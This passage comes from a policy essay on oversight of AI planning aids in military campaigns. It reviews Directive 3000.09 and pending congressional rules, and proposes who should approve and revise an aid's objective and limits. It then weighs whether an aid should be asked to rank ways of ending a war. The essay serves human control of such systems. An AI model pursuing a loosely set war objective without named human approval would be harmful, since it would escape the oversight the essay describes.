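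CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to software that directs weapons. Its definition would cover any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would still not cover a planning aid that needs a person to approve every plan.

Bills in Congress come closer to addressing the problem. The House version of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions on the use of force, including systems for "operational planning", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill does not explain that phrase, according to NOTUS. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves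 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate version would also require records of how systems select targets and a central file of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the current budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the rules.

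None of these texts requires a named person to approve a planning aid's objective, so a commander could comply with all of them and still instruct the aid to "end the conflict quickly".

### Who approves a change

Directive 3000.09 contains a useful model for revising an objective. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The same principle could apply to an objective, but with a faster procedure, because conditions in a war can change before a weapons-development review is finished.

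The person who approved a line of the objective should approve any change to it. In the border war, the head of government would sign changes to the purpose, the conditions for ending the war and the order of priorities. In the United States, the President or the Secretary of Defense approves termination criteria, so one of them would sign these changes. The commander can revise the measures of progress. If another country has lent troops on conditions, only that country can relax those conditions.

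Tightening a limit should be easier than loosening one. A commander who learns that an attack might bring the neighbour's ally into the war should be able to forbid it within minutes. Raising the 2 percent limit should require the head of government's signature, because the pressure to raise it will be greatest when the war is going badly.

The staff also needs a rule for changes of aim that nobody has formally announced. If a minister says on television that the two towns' status is open to negotiation, the government may have changed its aims, or the minister may be bargaining in public. A staff officer should ask the government which is true and suspend the ranking until it answers.

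Once the government approves a change to the objective, the staff should run the tests again and mark every earlier ranking as out of date. Plans already under way also need review, since forces may still be carrying out a course of action that conflicts with the new text. The staff should also rerun the tests when the model is replaced, even if the wording of the objective stays the same.

### Whether to give an aid this objective at all

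Some of the evidence supports keeping the end of a war out of planning software. Renic fears that a percentage for "success" will distract ministers from asking what kind of peace they want. Fujimoto and Benz argue that current safety methods cannot guarantee that leading models will reliably reduce risk in military settings, where countries react to each other. Lines 2 and 4 of the specification depend on forecasting what the enemy's leaders will do, and CSET says no system can ever remove the uncertainty from that question.

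The first argument for AI advice is that people decide poorly without it. Leaders start wars they cannot win, and commanders under pressure rely on mental shortcuts that often work but fail in predictable ways. An aid can compare more options than a tired staff can, and it may suggest one that everyone has dismissed. Elbaum and Panter call demands to restrict language models in national security premature, partly because the US government already uses them and will keep using them. That is a good reason to make the instructions safer, but a weaker reason to accept every use, since governments can rule out particular ones. For example, the Senate committee that wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

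Leaving the end of the war out of the objective also has risks. The aid will still rank plans, but by targets destroyed, days of fighting or whatever else the staff enters. It would have no basis for flagging a strike that kills the one general who could order a withdrawal. If a headquarters uses software to compare whole campaigns, including the conditions for peace seems safer than omitting them.

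Renic's worry still applies to what ministers do with the results. One answer is to limit the aid to checking military plans against terms the government has written, and warning when a plan would put those terms out of reach. Ministers set the terms and decide whether an enemy offer is good enough and when the war is over. The aid does not score offers.

A drawback of this division is that the aid might have found a compromise that ministers had overlooked. Before writing line 2, the government could recover part of this benefit by asking a model to list possible terms without scoring them.

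The division also depends on staff work that takes time and people. A headquarters that cannot keep the model fixed, run the tests or read the rejected plans should not use an aid to compare campaigns. It can still use one for narrower jobs such as planning routes, fuel and supply, where the staff can soon check its output against what happened.
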